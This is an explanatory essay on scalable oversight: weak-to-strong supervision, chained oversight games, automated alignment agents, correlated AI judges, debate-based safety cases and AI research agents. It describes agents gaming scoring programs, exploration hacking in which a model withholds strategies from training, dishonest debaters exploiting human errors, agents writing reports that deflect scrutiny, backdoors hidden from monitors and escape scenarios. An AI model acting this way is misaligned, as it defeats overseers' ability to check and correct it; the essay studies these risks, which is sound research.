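When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already had the relevant knowledge, so the supervisor only had to show it which task to do. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. For chess puzzles, passing the supervision through models of intermediate size worked best, which is a small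 version of the recursive loop.

The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. This result matters most for checking loops because a learned judge has to do the same task.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their test may have been too easy. The large models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. They had also had little training in imitating a small model's mistakes, while a future model will probably be good at imitating human mistakes.

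Researchers have since refined the method, but it still depends on the supervisor. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak supervisors and reports significantly better students. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error. These limits show that the supervisor must be accurate and have realistic confidence in its answers, and that a student trained for too long will start to copy the supervisor's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later studies kept the same three-model comparison. Kenton and colleagues also imitated a handover between generations by choosing a weaker, frozen judge for their debate training.

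### Oversight in several steps

If a weak overseer can't supervise a much stronger system, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate when this works. They gave overseers and systems Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use to predict results. An overseer with rating G beats a system with rating S with probability

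1 / (1 + 10^((S − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points below the system has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers had language models play four games against each other:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** The judge plays the overseer, and the debaters play the systems.
- **Backdoor Code.** The system hides a harmful function in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
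- **Wargames.** The system tries to escape from a fictional AI company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

In each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as a system. The team compared these with the model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were not harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the systems' ratings rose faster with general ability than the overseers' did, mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, rather than ones that were harder to detect.

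Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance that every step in a chain of oversight succeeds. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the chances were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They were lower for stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance.

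Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail. Whether it helps depends on how well the overseer would do against a system of its own general ability. The next table applies the formula to a system 800 points above the first overseer, assuming that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability on both sides:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
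|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

In the middle row, two steps mean that each overseer faces a system 400 points more capable, which exactly cancels the advantage it would have at equal ability. Each step then has a 50% chance of success, and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, each overseer keeps a lead of 200 points and wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. With ten steps, each overseer wins 86% of the time, but the whole chain is less likely to succeed than with four. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is always best, though its chances are poor.

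In three of the games, overseers improved faster than the systems they oversaw as general ability rose, so longer chains of oversight became worthwhile as the gap in ability grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps worked best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger gaps, because the attackers eventually overtook the overseers.

These percentages are useful for comparing methods, not as forecasts. The researchers measured only single steps and multiplied the results, so they did not test whether a mistake in one step makes the next more likely to fail. The systems were deceptive because the researchers instructed them to be, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. But the calculation does give developers a reason to look for tasks in which an overseer can beat a system of equal ability and in which overseers improve faster than the systems they oversee.

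### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have also begun to do some of the research on making other models behave well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

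A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five sets of questions about the fault. For each set, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has achieved half of the possible improvement, a result of 0.5. The program combined the results using a geometric mean, which favours improvement across all the tests. Two results of 0.5 give 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3. If a model doesn't improve on one of the tests, the combined result is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

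For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents did not know about. Methods chosen using that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

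Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents had imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these methods was among the reported results, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study also included a real handover to a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of ability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score to 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, with Anthropic's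 full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is encouraging for small steps between generations, but the gap in ability was only two points, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the score used to measure its success. More importantly, people had chosen the ten faults, and tests for them already existed. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

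### A faster loop and a reliable one

If AI systems speed up AI research, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether this feedback is strong enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

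Cunningham and colleagues start from the efficiency of AI training methods, which has roughly tripled each year. To achieve this, companies have had to roughly triple their research effort each year, counting both people and computing power. Tripling the efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort without more people or computers. Each point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, so 7 points would less than double research effort.

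They therefore conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet. They call this a rough calculation, and the 9% comes from hard-to-interpret reports of how much AI helps engineers. The figure also seems to be rising, so they don't rule out it passing the threshold soon.

Faster progress does not prove that each generation of models is making the next one better at improving AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, because more people and machines are working on it. The paper reserves the term *recursive self-improvement* for a sequence of systems in which each helps build a successor that can make comparable improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources.

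These measures of speed don't show whether the checkers' verdicts are still right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that count includes faulty lines. If each handover is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%, whether they take ten years or ten months. Over ten months, though, people have much less time to notice and repair a failure.

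Faster progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. They think mathematics, coding and similar work could plausibly speed up while abilities that are harder to check lag behind. Chen and colleagues see the same danger for alignment research. Some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single correction could take many long runs. Alignment research would then improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

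## Deciding whether to trust a verdict that no human can check

A developer can measure a checker's accuracy only on questions with known answers, but will use it on work where nobody knows the answer. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are right, and in tests the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted answers are then right. If the checker accepts 20% of the wrong answers on harder, untested questions, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 66%. The checker would also accept 41% of all answers instead of 28%, which the developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the generator.

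Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge. Developers can train them on easier tasks and rely on good behaviour carrying over to the hard ones, or they can find better ways to check the hard tasks, for example by splitting them into parts. Either way, developers need evidence that applies to questions without known answers.

### What tests can show and what they can miss

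One option is to set aside harder questions with known answers and measure how accuracy changes as difficulty rises. The trend may be a poor guide, because a flaw that is rare at one level can be common at the next. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions in which an AI replaces the essential reasoning with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. A panel of AI judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at contest level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of academic questions.

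Some shortcuts give reliable answers. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated that they were near 200,162 and tried primes in that area until the product matched. The match proves the answer, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, so their figures include some reliable answers.

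The panel's own errors matter more for a checking loop. Its members were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which solved 44%, 42% and 20% of a large set of similar problems. Experts confirmed 103 shortcuts in a sample of solutions, and the panel missed 40 (39%). It found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% of those in chemistry. Three capable models together can therefore overlook many faults in solutions to problems they often fail to solve. The study doesn't prove that a lack of ability caused the misses, because it did not separate the problems the judges could solve from those they couldn't. Song and colleagues' sudoku experiment is more direct evidence of that link, since the smaller models there gained practically nothing from checking their own answers.

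Developers can also plant errors in good work and count how many the checker finds. This may work even on a proof that nobody can grade as a whole, as long as the planted step is certainly false. If the checker catches all n planted errors, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its miss rate for such errors is below about 3/n, which is 1% when n is 300.

That limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. Wang's experiments showed that training shifts a generator towards the errors its checker misses, so a developer has to repeat the test during training, using the generator's own errors.

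Some verdicts lead to predictions that people can test later. For example, a theory about metals that a checker has approved may predict the melting point of a new alloy, which people can measure in a laboratory without understanding the theory. A judge that is easy to persuade can't distort this evidence. But a wrong theory can still make a right prediction, much as a model can reach a right answer by guessing. The panel attributed between 8% and 44% of right answers to shortcuts across the eleven models that Ren and colleagues tested.

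Predictions are also a poor way to rule out rare failures. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a safety method fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure could be catastrophic, a developer can't safely collect that evidence in real use and has to rely on simulations, which may leave out the circumstances that would cause the failure.

### Why agreement can mislead

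The cheapest evidence is agreement between several checkers. Suppose two checkers each accept a share f of wrong answers. The share that both accept is

f² + φf(1 − f)

Here φ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always fail on the same answers. If f is 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between errors (φ) | Wrong answers that both accept |
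|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compared people and AI models on questions about facts, unsafe actions, deception and other safety matters. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a model and a committee of three people. These figures cover errors of every kind, so the table is only an illustration. At a correlation of 0.60, two checkers together would let through six times as many wrong answers as two independent checkers.

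Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the error in the averaged verdict of K judges as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten independent judges would have a tenth of one judge's variance. If ρ is 0.6, they still have 64% of it, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%. In the experiments with small language models, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best judge alone.

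Judges with different designs can disagree with human ratings in the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They compared its ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts with those of three ordinary language models and with human ratings. From each of seven sets of texts, they took the 12 ratings where Jev disagreed most confidently with the human label. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items and matched Jev's answer in 242 of them (96.0%).

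Some repetition would happen by chance because the judges all tended to give low marks. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this rate at 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong mark to other items with the same correct label. A second model of Jev's type gave a similar result, with 86.5% of its confident errors repeated against an expected 47.9%. More expensive language models also repeated most of the errors, and panels of judges were not significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

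The human labels may explain some of this overlap. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and those people had disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. The human raters may also have known conventions that the judges didn't. The finding doesn't establish that AI judges share 96% of their real mistakes, but it gives strong reason not to assume that judges from different companies are independent. A developer can measure how far their errors overlap only on items with known answers, so a developer who relies on their agreement elsewhere is still trusting a verdict that no human can check.

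People offer a more independent check. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, human committees were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but on 12.7% of all items the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks and methods for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly using confidence, but even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than the better source alone.

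Helping people with AI also made their errors more like the AI's. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. A second method, in which Gemini split each task into parts, had much the same effect. The groups were not set up to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences may have contributed. A cautious developer can still keep part of the human check independent by collecting some verdicts before showing people any AI advice.

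### When people are wrong in the same direction

A person who makes occasional mistakes can still reliably judge a long argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves this for a person who questions one AI and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. In one example, the AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The person can test the result with a random list of zeros and ones instead of repeating the multiplication. A false product fails this test at least half the time, whatever the AI says.

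Suppose the person makes a mistake in at most 2% of these tests. A false product then has at most a 52% chance of passing one test, and at most a 0.52⁵, or 3.8%, chance of passing five. A true product passes all five at least 90% of the time. With ten tests, the figures are 0.14% and 82%. Extra tests catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

The theorem needs a limit on human error that holds for every false claim and every strategy the AI might use. A person who sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes may meet this condition, but one who always believes a certain falsehood does not, and asking them again only repeats the mistake. The same applies to the last step of a debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors at this step to average out during training, but not systematic ones.

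Such errors can do more damage than their frequency suggests. Suppose people misjudge only ten of the 1,000 small claims that could end a debate. A claim picked at random would be one of those ten 1% of the time, but a dishonest debater who can steer the argument may reach one of them every time. Training will reward this whether or not the debater knows why it works.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the human judgements that AI training depends on. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement that varies with context, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. They propose a research programme that would use cognitive and social science to make human supervision more reliable.

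A jury can help with some of these bottlenecks by sharing the work, cancelling out individual jurors' careless mistakes and showing where their values differ. But, as with the groups that judged debates, voting can't correct a mistake most jurors make, such as thinking 51 is prime.

More varied jurors would help if they made different mistakes. Tools can sometimes correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as a calculator would for the belief that 51 is prime. But the jurors have to suspect that they need the tool, or the rules of the debate have to require it.

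In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for debate rules that can cope with some of these errors. Irving assumes that people are right about most ordinary questions, and has the system report uncertainty when a debate depends too heavily on unusual ones. This gives up some useful answers to avoid false ones. Wei Dai, who has written about the limits of human judgement in AI alignment, asked in a comment on the post how anyone would decide what error rate to assume. Tests on questions with known answers can provide an estimate, but people may make more mistakes on the new questions that advanced AI systems raise.

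Success in experiments with human judges may also depend on the judges knowing things the models don't. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyzes earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods were effective. The judges in that work probably did well partly because they had such knowledge. As models learn more, judges will have less of this extra knowledge to help them notice false claims.

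Training can make the human check still weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that training on approval from tired or inattentive raters could reward behaviour that keeps oversight poor. For example, an agent might write reports that are pleasant to skim and discourage a closer look. The paper recommends comparing raters' approval with independent measures of how well they oversee the system. Planted errors could provide one such measure.

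### A safety case that rests on debate

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so someone deciding whether to use an AI system needs an argument that combines the different kinds. In a *safety case*, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe when people use it for a given purpose. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The risk they consider is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results.

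The agent would work in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and return something like a research paper. The company would then reset the data centre. Developers would train the agent with prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator gives probabilities for a prover's sub-claims, and would keep training it while it is in use.

The case has four main claims: the debaters have learned to play the game well, playing it well leads to right answers, accuracy stays high in use, and the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The second claim compares a debate with an imaginary process in which people judge the end of every possible line of argument. This process would be too long to run, but a single debate between strong players should still indicate its result, much as one game of Go indicates which of two strong players is better.

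The table divides the four claims into smaller ones and shows what supports each:

| Claim | Support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters of limited size exist | Theorem | The limit may be far too large for practice |
| Training has levelled off | Experiment | The debaters may have settled on a poor strategy |
| They have settled on nearly the best play | Neither | A result for much simpler games may not carry over to neural networks |
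| Debate gives nearly the same answer as the full process | Theorem | It requires good play |
| The full process can recognise the truth | Neither | Some knowledge is hard to turn into step-by-step arguments |
| People's errors at the end are small enough | Experiment | Tests use questions with known answers |
| Small errors don't change the conclusion | Neither | The argument may be too sensitive |
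| Accuracy stays high in use | Theorem, if the reward is perfect | Real rewards contain errors |
| Occasional errors can't cause a disaster | Neither | The agent might persuade people or escape its restrictions |

"Experiment" here means that a developer can test the claim. Existing results are mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied the theorems on prover-estimator debate after the sketch appeared. The sketch could use a different kind of debate if someone finds better rules.

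The largest gap is in the claim that play is nearly optimal. A model could use *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, Bob might never use a good objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Alice's lies would then keep earning rewards, and the scores would level off as if training had succeeded.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this. One is to continue training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, there were probably no much better objections for Bob to find. But further training might miss the same objections that earlier training missed, especially if Bob is extremely unlikely to come up with them. A complete guarantee would require getting a model to reveal everything it knows that people could verify, which may be nearly as hard as making it honest.

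The case is also limited to *low-stakes* settings, where a few wrong decisions can't do much harm. If each decision can do at most ρ damage, and the agent makes k decisions between rounds of training, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if each decision can lose at most $1,000 and the agent makes 50 decisions between rounds, it could lose at most $50,000 before training could respond. With a perfect training reward, the total loss compared with an ideal system would grow no faster than ρk√T over T steps, so the average loss per step would fall.

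This reasoning fails if one wrong decision could release a dangerous system or destroy something irreplaceable, because later training can't undo the harm. Many small errors could also be dangerous if the agent coordinates them. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does the worst possible harm. An agent with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors in 1,000 actions, so the developer has to show that ten coordinated bad actions could not cause a disaster.

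The sketch adds a stricter check for the final research paper. Developers would hold several debates about whether the paper is true and use it only if it passes them all. This protects well against chance errors, but less well against a flaw that every debate would miss for the same reason.

Buhl and colleagues exclude extremely superhuman systems and questions about values. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case from the sketch. The sketch is most useful for showing which missing results would matter, since even a perfect theorem about debate would leave the claims about training and human judgement unsupported.

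### Two research projects by AI agents

The agent in the safety case would produce research that no exact checker can grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a current agent on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

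The two AI papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them hand-picked or artificial, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

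The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewers' verdicts were useful, but they covered only two weak papers, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. This experiment couldn't test whether the reviewers can recognise good research, which a loop also needs.

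The human verdicts are uncertain too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is too small to measure how often agents succeed at research, and the team plans to test more papers with newer models.

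### Can AI systems oversee each other?

Irving and colleagues believe that people can supervise work far beyond their own ability by combining many small judgements. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. On this view, nobody has to trust either debater, and the theorems on debate show that small judgements can in principle be enough.

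The hope depends on people making small judgements well. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and others gave each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Irving points out that systematic human bias could make the full process fail even without debate as a shortcut. A defender can reply that better tools, training and rules may improve the small judgements, and that researchers can test this directly, while a single verdict on a whole research project is much harder to study.

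John Wentworth criticises plans of this kind in *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), comparing them to releasing one giant monster to fight another. He objects that if developers can't tell whether the first AI is trustworthy, adding a second to watch it leaves them needing a reason to trust the second. If they knew how to build a trustworthy overseer, they could use the same method to build a trustworthy worker. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots or cooperate against the judge.

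Oversight within a company can create the same dependence on a larger scale. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a circular dependence that arises if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that later oversee AI. An error or deliberate weakness in that software could hide later errors. The paper also predicts that people will examine AI work less closely as its volume grows and they come to trust it.

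The best reply to Wentworth is that moving the problem to an overseer can also make it smaller, because the overseer doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It can have a narrower task, and people can require it to produce evidence that they can check without trusting it. For example, users of the proof kernel that Claude wrote can rely on a machine-checked proof and on other kernels. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is 3, the judge can run the program on that input, whether or not the critic is honest.

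Wentworth's objection is much stronger when the overseer reports that it found nothing wrong. The judge can't test a criticism that nobody made, and a dishonest overseer can stay silent as easily as an honest one. Developers can plant errors to check whether the overseer reports faults they already know about. To infer that it would also report unknown faults, they must assume that it can find them and that it doesn't recognise the planted errors as a test.
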